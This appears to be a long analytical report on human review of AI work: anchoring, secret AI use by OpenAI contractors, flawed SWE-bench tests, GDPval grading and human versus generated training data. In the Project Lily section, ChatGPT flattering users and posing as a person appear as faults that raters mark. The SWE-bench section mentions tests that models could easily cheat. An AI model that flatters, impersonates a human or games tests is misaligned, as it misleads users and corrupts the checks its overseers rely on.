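Human answers can also anchor the AI's analysis. In the group that answered first, physicians pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. GPT-4 was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggest that the answers still influenced its analysis. A safer method is to run the model on the case alone and save its output before combining it with the physician's answers.

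Another option is to show people several possible answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) took the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident and showed people the two answers it rated most likely, with an explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. They gained 17 points when the model's main answer was right and five points, which could be chance, when it was wrong. Many people anchored on the first answer and discounted the second, even when it was correct.

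A team at Google DeepMind had more success by leaving out the AI's answer. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked crowd workers whether AI-generated sentences were factually accurate. The team tested nine kinds of assistance on 280 sentences that an AI checker was unsure about.

| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
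| No assistance | 71% correct | 62% correct |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79% correct | 64% correct |
| Quotations, reasoning and the AI's verdict | 86% correct | Significantly worse than unaided |
| Two opposing AI arguments | No significant change | No significant change |

Showing reviewers only quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Showing them opposing arguments kept a single verdict from swaying them, but also removed the benefit.

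In a later round, the same pool of workers had become better at the task without help, and showing them quotations no longer improved their accuracy. Showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate than they were unaided. A project that relies on assisted reviewers therefore needs to keep comparing them with unaided ones.

### When people and AI do better together

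The MIT experiment had no known correct answers to compare with, so it could not show whether people and the model were more accurate together than apart. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) addressed that question by pooling 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

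On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23). Comparing assisted reviewers only with unaided ones can therefore show a real improvement even when the AI alone would have done better.

The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). One team in the analysis used the same design for three tasks, two of which show this contrast. On photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

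Human-AI combinations lost accuracy when people had to choose from fixed options (g = −0.27), as most labelling requires. They did better at creating open-ended content (g = 0.19), although that gain could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found a possible reason. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants were given the correct answers as they worked. Where the AI explained its answers, combinations with this feedback tended to beat both people and AI alone (g = 0.30), while those without it did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.31). The first figure is uncertain enough that there may be no gain, and none of the experiments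 varied feedback alone. A labelling project could try this kind of feedback by mixing in items with known answers and showing reviewers the answer after each one.

Another approach is to keep the judgements separate and choose between them. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict when it was confident and otherwise used the majority verdict of several people. This raised accuracy from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3% when the people were unaided and 91.3% when they saw the quotations. Xu and colleagues tried the same kind of rule on a wider range of tasks and gained only 0.4 points, from 68.9% to 69.3%, which could be due to chance. People were right and GPT-5-mini wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence poorly predicted which ones.

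Research in medicine is more encouraging. Most of the 140 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of work up to October 2025, reported benefits from combining people and AI. But they defined success in different ways, and some may have compared the combination with people alone, which is an easier test. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both people and AI models were more accurate than people or AI alone, because the two made different kinds of error that partly cancelled out. Anchoring would reduce that benefit by leading people to repeat the AI's errors.

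## What OpenAI's contractors show about the cost of human checking

In the MIT experiment, the researchers showed annotators a model's labels. Annotators who work unsupervised can also ask a chatbot without telling anyone. In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for doing this. A buyer of such labels pays human rates for a model's judgement, which may repeat the errors the human check was meant to catch. Guarding against this raises the price of a trustworthy human label, which is already several times the pay for a single judgement.

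### The work and the dismissals

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes one of the projects, in which hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. For each task, a contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user wants, then rates and criticises several replies. Faults include flattery and ChatGPT posing as a person. The work paid more than $50 an hour, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026). One reviewer called it "very rote" and said the instructions kept changing and often conflicted.

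*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors from various OpenAI projects, which can involve more than 10,000 people. Two of the three said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. A contractor who admitted using AI shared what they said was their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

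Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, an agency that recruits experts to train AI. Mercor told 404 Media that its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. OpenAI declined to comment, according to the extract in Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026). The interviews and documents are good evidence that dismissals happen, but they do not show what share of contractors use AI.

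### How reviewers decide who used AI

Some contractors review the work of others for signs of AI use, such as repetitive words, heavy use of em dashes and very fast work. They must judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue, and may not use AI detectors such as GPTZero, which their instructions describe as unreliable. They also may not use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation.

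Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. Some people like dashes, experienced raters work quickly, and anyone who criticises hundreds of similar replies will repeat themselves. Under the instructions, reviewers must not explain their suspicions, because that would help people hide their AI use. This makes it hard for a wrongly accused contractor to reply.

Speed looks like a particularly weak sign of AI use. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave a survey about drones to 250 crowd workers in July and August 2025. In most versions of the survey, they suspected AI use if a worker admitted it or if the worker's copying and pasting suggested it. Suspected users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others. That difference could be due to chance, but a reviewer looking for fast work would expect the opposite.

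Two researchers also read the answers and judged which ones AI had written. They cleared 11 participants flagged by the copying records or self-reports, and suspected six who had not been flagged. The records are not proof either, so nobody knows which of these judgements were correct. Most of the six apparent false accusations were on Prolific, a platform where few participants seemed to use AI.

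False accusations make up a larger share of all accusations when AI use is rare. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of AI users and wrongly suspect 5% of everyone else. If 8% of 1,000 contractors use AI, the reviewers accuse 64 of the 80 users and 46 of the 920 others, so 42% of the accusations are wrong. If 84% use AI, the same error rates make only about 1% of the accusations wrong.

Researchers who buy crowd work face the same problem. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowd workers. Forty-four of those 100 had seen answers they believed came from AI. The most common signs were an AI-like style and unusually fast work. Seventeen of the 44 rejected submissions and seven withheld payment, although the paper warns against penalising people on such unreliable evidence. Nine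 of the 155 researchers admitted using AI for parts of the survey.

### Estimates of secret AI use

The best-known early estimate comes from Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. In June 2023, they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, $1 per summary of a medical abstract, and received 46 distinct summaries from 44 people. GPTZero had detected only six of ten summaries they made with ChatGPT, so they trained their own classifier on human text from an earlier study and 320 ChatGPT summaries.

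The classifier attributed 15 to 21 of the 46 summaries (33% to 46%) to AI, depending on the confidence threshold. Sampling error alone widens that range to between 20% and 61%. Keystroke records showed that workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting, and at the stricter threshold the classifier labelled all five as human. This is some evidence that it doesn't mistake human writing for AI, but five summaries are a small test.

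*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), a follow-up, estimated AI use at about 30%. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut use by about half. Summaries written with AI were good but resembled one another. Those from workers asked not to use AI contained fewer of the important keywords, so enforcing human work can lower the apparent quality.

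Xu and Malkin's newer figures vary far more. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk of using AI, although the survey, pay and entry requirements were the same. On Mechanical Turk, 41% of participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together or been the same person. Disabling copy and paste there reduced suspected AI use to at least 27.5%, but 29% of the answers were then useless, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. On Prolific, nobody appeared to use AI when asked not to, but only four of 50 had appeared to without the request.

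These estimates all come from tasks that involved writing, and they may not apply to OpenAI's contractors, who have different skills, pay and supervision. Project Lily's written summaries and criticisms give reviewers some evidence to inspect, whereas a contractor who only clicks on a score leaves no text.

### Why extra raters may not help

Buyers often pay several people to label each item so that one person's mistake does not decide the result. This works best when the raters make different mistakes. If one honest rater notices the fault in a faulty model-generated item 80% of the time, a majority of three such raters working independently notices it about 90% of the time.

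If each rater has a 30% chance of copying the verdict of a model that misses the fault, each notices it only 56% of the time, and a majority of the three does so 59% of the time. The buyer pays for three human labels and gets a worse check than one honest rater would provide. A different model might notice the fault, but a buyer who wants a model's opinion can get it directly, which Veselovsky and colleagues note would probably be cheaper.

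Buyers also commonly use hidden test questions, whose answers they already know, which can catch careless or hostile raters. One contractor told Cox that they either chose replies at random or picked the worst, to sabotage the models. But a rater who copies from AI will pass any test that the AI can pass. The most useful test questions are therefore ones that models tend to get wrong or answer in a recognisable way.

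Xu and Malkin's survey included a question of the second kind: "What's the shape of a red ball?" About 80% of suspected AI users called it a sphere or spherical, while 69% of the others wrote "round" or "circle". Such answers are at most weak evidence of AI use, since many people know the word "sphere" and workers can learn to change their answer.

Ordinary comprehension questions can still help identify AI use. Only 67% of suspected AI users answered one such question correctly, compared with 91% of other participants, even though current chatbots answered it easily. Some participants may have used AI for the written answers but clicked carelessly through the multiple-choice questions.

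### From hourly pay to a finished label

Pay for human judgement varies widely. Xu and Malkin paid general crowd workers the equivalent of $15 an hour in 2025. Project Lily's reported rate in 2026 was more than $50 an hour. Listings for civil rights attorneys offered up to $400 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour*, published in October 2026, though this advertised maximum may differ from what anyone earned.

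The type of worker has changed as models have improved. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) described people in Kenya labelling toxic text for OpenAI. By 2025, the labelling company Scale AI had gradually added better-paid contractors with doctorates, nursing qualifications and other advanced degrees (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI was by then relying more on newer suppliers such as Mercor.

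An hourly rate covers only the rater's time. The example below follows 1,000 items through a project with ten raters. It applies a $50 hourly rate, based on the reports about Project Lily, to everyone involved. All other figures are assumptions.

| Part of the work | Assumption | Cost per finished label |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 6 minutes | $5.00 |
| Two more ratings by other people | 6 minutes each | $10.00 |
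| Hidden test questions | One for every ten real ratings | $1.50 |
| Training | Four hours for each of the ten raters | $2.00 |
| Settling disagreements | 12 minutes on one item in five | $2.00 |
| Audit | 6 minutes on one finished label in ten | $0.50 |
| Replacing one rater dismissed for using AI | Training a new person and repeating 330 ratings | $1.85 |
| Total | | $22.85 |

The finished label costs more than four and a half times as much as the first rating, even without the agency's fee, the software, or the time needed to write instructions and test questions. The same design would cost $6.86 per label at $15 an hour and $182.80 at $400 an hour. The cost depends just as much on the time per item. The MIT crowd workers spent 54 seconds on each quote when they worked unaided, which at $15 an hour would cost about 23 cents per person, or $1.13 for the five people who labelled each quote.

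Calling in a third rater only when the first two disagree saves money. If they disagree on 15% of items, this cuts $4.25 from the $22.85. But two raters who copy the same wrong answer will agree, so the third rater will never check their mistake.

The project also takes nearly two weeks at 20 hours a week, because each rater has four hours of training and 33 hours of rating. If the agency dismisses someone at the end, a replacement needs almost two more weeks. If the instructions changed, as the Project Lily reviewer described, one hour of retraining for all ten raters would add 50 cents to every label, not counting the cost of regrading earlier items.

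Higher pay might attract more skilled or careful people, but it does not guarantee honest work. Xu and Malkin offered the same pay on both platforms and found very different rates of suspected AI use. Where workers are recruited can therefore matter a great deal.

### Costs to workers and users

Human checking can harm the workers who do it. In 2025 the outsourcing company GlobalLogic laid off more than 200 contractors who had reviewed and edited answers from Google's Gemini chatbot, the Deccan Herald reported, citing an investigation by *WIRED*. According to an extract from the investigation on Slashdot, internal documents suggested that GlobalLogic was using the contractors' work to train a system that would replace them. Two workers filed complaints with the US labour board, alleging that the company had fired them unfairly, one for raising pay transparency.

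People who train OpenAI's models face similar insecurity. In 2023, the agency Invisible Technologies laid off dozens of contractors doing this work, according to Business Insider's *An outsourcing firm cut dozens of contractors* (2023). *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT* (2026) describes contractors from fields such as farming and aviation who wrote tasks based on their own jobs. One of them said everyone knew they were "basically training AI to replace us".

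Poor morale may also make the labels worse. The dismissed contractor told Cox that they had "needed a little boost" and had felt no joy in the work. Two accounts, this one and the saboteur's, are too few to show how much low morale contributes to bad labels, but the hourly rate would not reflect either problem.

The companies have a reasonable case for a strict ban, because a buyer usually cannot tell whether a contractor used AI to correct their grammar or to make the judgement for them. But a ban also applies to people who judge well and want help with their English. Companies could instead let contractors declare what they used AI for and keep those labels separate. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, some researchers had workers who volunteered this information, and some kept suspected AI answers in their data with a warning attached. Contractors are unlikely to disclose their AI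 use if they would lose their job for it.

Human checking can also reduce the privacy of the people whose data the contractors read. OpenAI hides usernames and filters out personal details, but it acknowledges that the filter can miss some. Constantin (2026) argues in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that European law requires OpenAI to tell users about the contractors when it collects their conversations, even if the contractors cannot identify anyone. When 404 Media asked where OpenAI had told users that people might read their chats, the company answered only after publication, pointing to a help page.

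## Human review of the SWE-bench tests for AI-written code

Reviewers can miss serious faults even when they are skilled, trained and honest. SWE-bench, a benchmark that measures whether AI models can fix problems in real software, is a well-documented example. A model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, then generates a change to the code, called a patch. Programs called unit tests accept or reject the patch. Hardly anyone reads the patches, so the scores depend on the tests being fair. In 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers check the tests and descriptions, and it discarded more than two-thirds of the tasks they reviewed. A later audit found serious faults in at least 82 of the 500 tasks OpenAI kept.

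### How the tests judge a patch

Each task comes from a problem that developers of one of 12 open-source Python projects have already fixed and written tests for. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Others already pass on the old code and check whether the patch has broken anything else. The model's patch must pass both sets of tests, which the model does not see.

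The developers wrote their tests to confirm one particular fix, so the tests may reject other correct ones. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The problem description says that a function ignores a setting called "copy". The test requires the function to warn users, with exact wording, that the setting is unused and will be removed, so a patch that made the setting work would fail. The developers settled on this wording in a discussion that the model is not given.

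### The 2024 review

Three developers reviewed each of 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, which makes about 5,100 reviews. To qualify, they had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled carefully. They rated each task on two main questions:

- Is the description too vague for the task to be fair?
- Would the tests reject valid solutions?

The answers ran from 0 (no problem) to 3, and a 2 or 3 meant the task was unfit for use. Reviewers could also report other major faults, such as tests that a model could easily cheat.

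OpenAI used the most severe of the three answers, so a single reviewer could remove a task. This rule flagged 38.3% of the tasks for their descriptions and 61.1% for their tests, and removed 68.3% overall. OpenAI chose 500 of the roughly 540 remaining tasks, including as many of the hardest as possible, and called the set SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the increase did not come only from removing hard tasks.

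Removing a task when any one of three reviewers flags it catches more faulty tasks but also discards more sound ones. If each reviewer independently caught 70% of the faulty tasks and wrongly flagged 20% of the sound ones, the three together would catch 97% of the faulty tasks but discard 49% of the sound ones. OpenAI could accept these losses because it had far more tasks than it needed. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) puts reviewing at about $100 and just over an hour of work per task, or roughly $170,000 for 1,699 tasks.

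### Narrow and wide tests

By early 2026, the best models solved about 81% of SWE-bench Verified, and progress had slowed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models. It covered 138 tasks that o3, an older OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The review found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

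In 49 tasks, the tests were too narrow, meaning that they required details of the original fix that a correct solution does not need. One task concerns pylint, a program that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of it. According to the description, the diagrams should show the types that programmers have declared. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the developers created for their own fix and which does not appear in the description. A patch that draws correct diagrams but lacks a function with that name fails before the tests check any diagram.

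In another 26 tasks, the tests were too wide, meaning they checked for behaviour the task description did not ask for. One of these tasks concerns `nthroot_mod`, a function in the mathematics library SymPy that solves equations in modular arithmetic. The developers' original change fixed three problems with the function. The task description covers only one, a missing solution at zero, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the problem described but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had various other faults.

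The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model had trouble solving. Even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, 82 of the 500 would be flawed, so the minimum rate is 16.4%. This is well above the 5% to 10% that the research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated with confidence. One of its reasons was that the projects had accepted all of the original fixes. That is good evidence that those fixes work, but the tests could still reject a different correct fix. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

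A study of all 500 tasks suggests a higher rate. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each task's description and tests, and counted the tests as too strict if both models classified them that way. The models flagged 117 tasks (23%). Aggarwal and Hu also tested the pair on tasks already known to be fair or unfair. The pair flagged 89% of the unfair tasks, which came from outside the 500, and 4% of the fair ones, which were Verified tasks that the 2024 reviewers had cleared and nearly all of the best systems had solved. Correcting for these error rates hardly changes the estimate. But the known cases were unusually clear, so the pair may do worse on borderline tasks.

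### Why the models' failures were useful

An unfair test rejects correct patches, so even strong models keep failing it. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best systems had solved, but only 5% of those that nearly all had solved. OpenAI in effect used o3's failures to choose which tasks to review. Reviewing each selected task six times took about 830 reviews, whereas doing the same for all 500 tasks would have taken 3,000.

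This method would have worked much less well in 2024. GPT-4o failed two-thirds of the Verified tasks, often because they were too hard for it, so a failure was weak evidence of an unfair test. As models improved, unfair tests caused a larger share of the remaining failures. The audit also found that some models had seen the answers in training. Those models could pass tests that were unfair to anyone who hadn't seen the answers, so the method is still imperfect.

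To spot a narrow test, the 2024 reviewers also had to imagine a correct patch that it would reject, which was difficult. A name such as `get_annotation` looks harmless in a test and matches the original fix. Many of the reviewers were new to the projects, although they had time to study the code. By 2026, OpenAI had 64 attempts by o3 at every task and could look among them for correct patches that had failed.

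The reviewers removed about 1,160 tasks, but 82 of the tasks they kept are known to be faulty. Even if every removed task was faulty, the three reviewers together missed nearly 7% of the faulty tasks. If they missed faults independently, each must have missed about 40%. Both figures are higher if some of the removed tasks were sound, as OpenAI expected. Alternatively, some faults may have been hard for everyone to see, in which case a fourth reviewer doing the same job would have helped very little.

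Running code can make such faults easier to confirm. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-Gym, a similar set of tasks for training models. When an AI auditor suspected that a test was too strict, it had to write a patch that followed the description and show that the test rejected it. A model still decided whether the patch was a reasonable solution, but a person could inspect the evidence. Repairing the tasks was harder, and only 184 of 588 attempts to add the missing requirement to a description passed a second audit without giving away the solution.

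Aggarwal and Hu instead loosened tests that were too strict. For example, one task is to stop a date form from crashing when someone enters an enormous year, but the test requires the form to return exactly "0-0-0". Claude rewrote the tests for the flagged tasks to allow other reasonable solutions. When the researchers reran 2,186 rejected patches from the 30 best systems, 61% passed. Counting all the passing patches as correct would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each system's score and change the rank of 28 of the 30.

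Some of those patches are probably wrong, because loosening any test lets more patches pass. When the researchers forced Claude to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches those tests had rejected then passed. Most of the newly passing patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one.

### Tests that accept bad code

Examining failed patches cannot reveal tests that are too easy, because models pass those tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR therefore had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks. Maintainers are the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Most of the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, and they were not told whether a human or an AI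 had written each one. METR's own staff had done the reviewing in an earlier, smaller comparison.

The maintainers approved 68% of the human fixes, although the projects had accepted all of them. METR allowed for this by dividing every approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%. After that adjustment, about half of the AI patches that passed the tests were not good enough to accept. On average, the models scored 24 points lower under maintainer review than on the tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

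Only some of these rejections point to faults in the tests. Some patches failed to fix the problem or broke other code, which good tests should catch. Maintainers rejected others because the code was wordy or did not follow the project's style, which the tests were not meant to measure. The models also had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise after feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may write code that maintainers like better.

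Stronger tests give a better idea of how much faulty code the original tests accept. Aggarwal and Hu describe SWE-ABS, a project that generated plausible but wrong patches and wrote tests to reject them. The new tests rejected about 20% of the previously accepted patches from the 30 best systems.

METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one task. Unlike OpenAI, METR did not select tasks that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are most common, so this result does not necessarily conflict with OpenAI's audit. The 31 patches were not a random sample, so they are weak evidence about the benchmark as a whole.

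### The audits of SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. Many of SWE-bench Pro's task descriptions list specific requirements, which should make narrow tests fairer. In July, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

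An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents with access to each project's code then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision. They found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1% of the benchmark). The engineers formed their own opinions before seeing the automated analysis, which should have reduced anchoring. But they reviewed only flagged tasks, so the results do not show how many broken tasks the filter missed or how often the engineers would have called a sound task broken.

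Engineers and agents differed most on tests that checked too little. Engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), and agents in 4.1% (about 30). A likely reason is that to find a missing test, a reviewer has to work out what the feature should do and notice that no test covers it.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 random tasks that used Claude for the analysis, also found many tests that were too lenient. One task is to let people register on a forum with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an address. Another test checks whether 3 is "not one of" the numbers 5, 3.14159 and 4, and wrongly requires the result to be false. The project's developers later corrected this mistake, but the benchmark contains the old test.

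The data company Datacurve ran ten model configurations three times each on 30 random tasks and had an AI judge decide whether each patch worked. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the tests rejected 24% of the correct patches and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones. On Datacurve's own benchmark, DeepSWE, the figures were 1.1% and 0.3%.

The figures for SWE-bench Pro cannot apply equally to every model. If the tests rejected 24% of correct patches, a perfect model would score 76%, but the best score OpenAI reported on the public tasks was 80.3%. The 30 tasks may have been unusually bad, or the AI judge may have approved patches that did not work. Stronger models may also be better at guessing what the tests require. Datacurve has an interest in the comparison because it was promoting a rival benchmark, but OpenAI's engineers agree that the faults are widespread.

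### Experts grading whole pieces of work in GDPval

Another option is to have people judge the finished work directly. OpenAI did this for *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, law and engineering. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the document, spreadsheet or other product that an expert made in response. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created the tasks from their own work, and each task went through about five human reviews.

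For a public set of 220 tasks, experts compared a model's work with that of another expert in the same occupation and chose the better one or called a tie. The files weren't labelled with their source, but graders could sometimes guess it from the style, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models tested in 2025, with graders rating its work at least as good as the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons.

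This kind of grading avoids the problem with `get_annotation`, because an expert can accept a good solution that nobody anticipated. But experts often disagree about which piece of work is better. A preference for the model counted as 1, a preference for the human as 0 and a tie as 0.5, and agreement was one minus the difference between two graders' scores. Pairs of experts averaged 70.8%, compared with about 50% for random choices between two equally matched pieces of work.

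An automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, only five points below the rate at which they agreed with each other. But it did worse on the output of OpenAI's stronger models, possibly because AI judges tend to favour work like their own, so it is least reliable for comparing those models. It also could not properly grade 12 of the 220 tasks, some of which needed internet access or software that it lacked. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts.

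A simple preference also doesn't show how bad a failure is. When other experts re-examined tasks on which GPT-5 had lost, they most often called its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They preferred GPT-5's work in 23% of the ratings. They judged it unfit for use in about 29%, including roughly 3% in which they judged it catastrophic, as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer would be.

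Experts grading a GDPval task for the first time took 109 minutes on average, which would cost $86 at typical wages for the occupation. Each model completed each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, for 1,980 comparisons per model. At the first-time rate, that is about 3,600 hours and $170,000, although graders were probably faster when they saw a task again. The 2024 review of SWE-bench would have cost about the same by the estimate above, but developers could run the resulting tests on every later model for very little money, whereas GDPval requires new human grading for each model.

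Checking also reduces the time a model can save at work. GPT-5 finished the tasks about 90 times as fast as the experts, who took nearly seven hours on average. But Patwardhan and colleagues calculated that having an expert review GPT-5's work, and redo the task whenever that work was worse than a human's, would be only 1.12 times as fast as having the expert do the task alone. With GPT-4o, whose work was rarely good enough, the process would be slower than the expert working alone.

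## Mixing human and generated examples in training data

Training data can tolerate more errors than a benchmark can, so projects often let a model write most of the training examples and pay people for the rest. The minimum human share depends on the task and on whether people write examples or check them.

### Replacing human examples step by step

In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) used eight existing datasets. Four were for fact verification, in which a model decides whether a passage supports a claim, and four were for answering questions about a passage. For each original example, GPT-3.5 wrote a new one from the same passage. Ashok and May then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on sets of a fixed size, raising the share of generated examples from zero to 100%.

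On almost all datasets, scores fell only slightly until the share of generated examples reached 90%, then dropped sharply. The table shows the question answering results in BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100. The last two columns show averages of three runs from a second experiment with 5,000 examples.

| Dataset | All human | 90% generated | All generated | 5,000 generated | 4,875 generated and 125 human |
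|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 47.9 | 44.5 | 18.2 | 19.1 | 38.4 |
| FairyTaleQA | 39.3 | 38.1 | 30.1 | 28.4 | 36.9 |
| QAConv | 35.1 | 34.8 | 30.2 | 35.2 | 37.4 |
| ROPES | 67.0 | 71.0 | 62.1 | 59.6 | 69.5 |

Replacing generated examples with 125 human ones raised the score in all 12 runs. Using 250 gave no consistent further gain. Fact verification also improved when 2.5% of the examples were human, but the results were unstable in sets of 1,000, where 2.5% is only 25 examples.

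Even the fully generated sets partly relied on human input. Each prompt to GPT-3.5 included three examples from the human dataset. It also specified whether the claim should be true or false, because without that instruction about 90% of the claims came out true. A project that starts with no human data would have neither advantage.

### What 200 human examples are worth

Ashok and May also estimated how many generated examples it takes to match a few human ones. They trained models on generated sets of different sizes and fitted a curve to the scores:

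score = a + b × log(number of generated examples)

They then added 200 human examples to a generated set, measured the new score, and used the curve to find how large a purely generated set would need to be to match that score.

Suppose the curve gives 70% accuracy for 1,000 generated examples and 75% for 10,000. If adding 200 human examples to the smaller set raises its accuracy to 75%, they are worth 9,000 generated examples, or 45 each. Human examples are the cheaper way to get this gain if each costs less than 45 times as much as a generated one. This ratio is very sensitive to small differences in accuracy. If accuracy had reached 76%, each human example would have been worth 74 generated ones.

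On WANLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, 200 human examples helped as much as an average of 17,671 additional generated ones, so the two break even when a human example costs about 88 times as much as a generated one. (The paper's text gives 73 and reverses the two prices.) The middle half of the estimates of this ratio for WANLI ran from 49 to 115. The median ratio was about 30 for ROPES and 185 for FairyTaleQA, but only 1.2 for FEVER, a fact-verification dataset on which more data of either kind soon stopped helping.

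Actual price ratios can be much higher than 88. *Task-Aware LLM Routing with Multi-Level Task-Profile-Guided Data Synthesis for Cold-Start Scenarios* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 wrote 17,880 questions with answers for about $14. The paper estimates that paying people to do the same work would have cost over $6,000, or more than 400 times as much, even at a wage of $30 for an eight-hour day. At $15 an hour, the ratio would be about 1,650.

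At these prices, matching the gain on WANLI costs about $265 with 200 human examples or $14 with 17,671 generated ones. Both sums are small, so it matters more whether generated examples can reach the same score at all. For FairyTaleQA, the fitted curve implied that this would require an average of about 282,000 extra generated examples, which Ashok and May take as a sign that human data may allow performance that generated data cannot reach.

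### Better generators and fixed budgets

GPT-3.5 is now a very old model. Ashok and May repeated the experiment with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as generators, and including a small share of human examples still helped, but those models are from 2024 or earlier.

*What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) found no safe range for the share of generated data. Performance declined gradually as the share rose, and even 10% increased the test loss. Loss depends on how much probability a model gives to the exact reference text, so it can rise when the model's wording changes, even if its answers are still right. That may explain part of the difference from Ashok and May's results.

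A more recent comparison used preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one. Developers use such pairs to train models towards answers that people like. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) spent the same amount on human or generated pairs and trained three small models on each. They put the price of a human pair at $1.30 and that of a generated pair at about 1 cent for helpful conversation and 2 cents for summaries, so $100 bought 76 human pairs or about 9,800 generated conversation pairs.

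Checking accounted for almost all of the cost of the generated pairs. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the conversations for $16. A larger model then compared the two answers in each pair 32 times and took the majority verdict, which cost $1,053.

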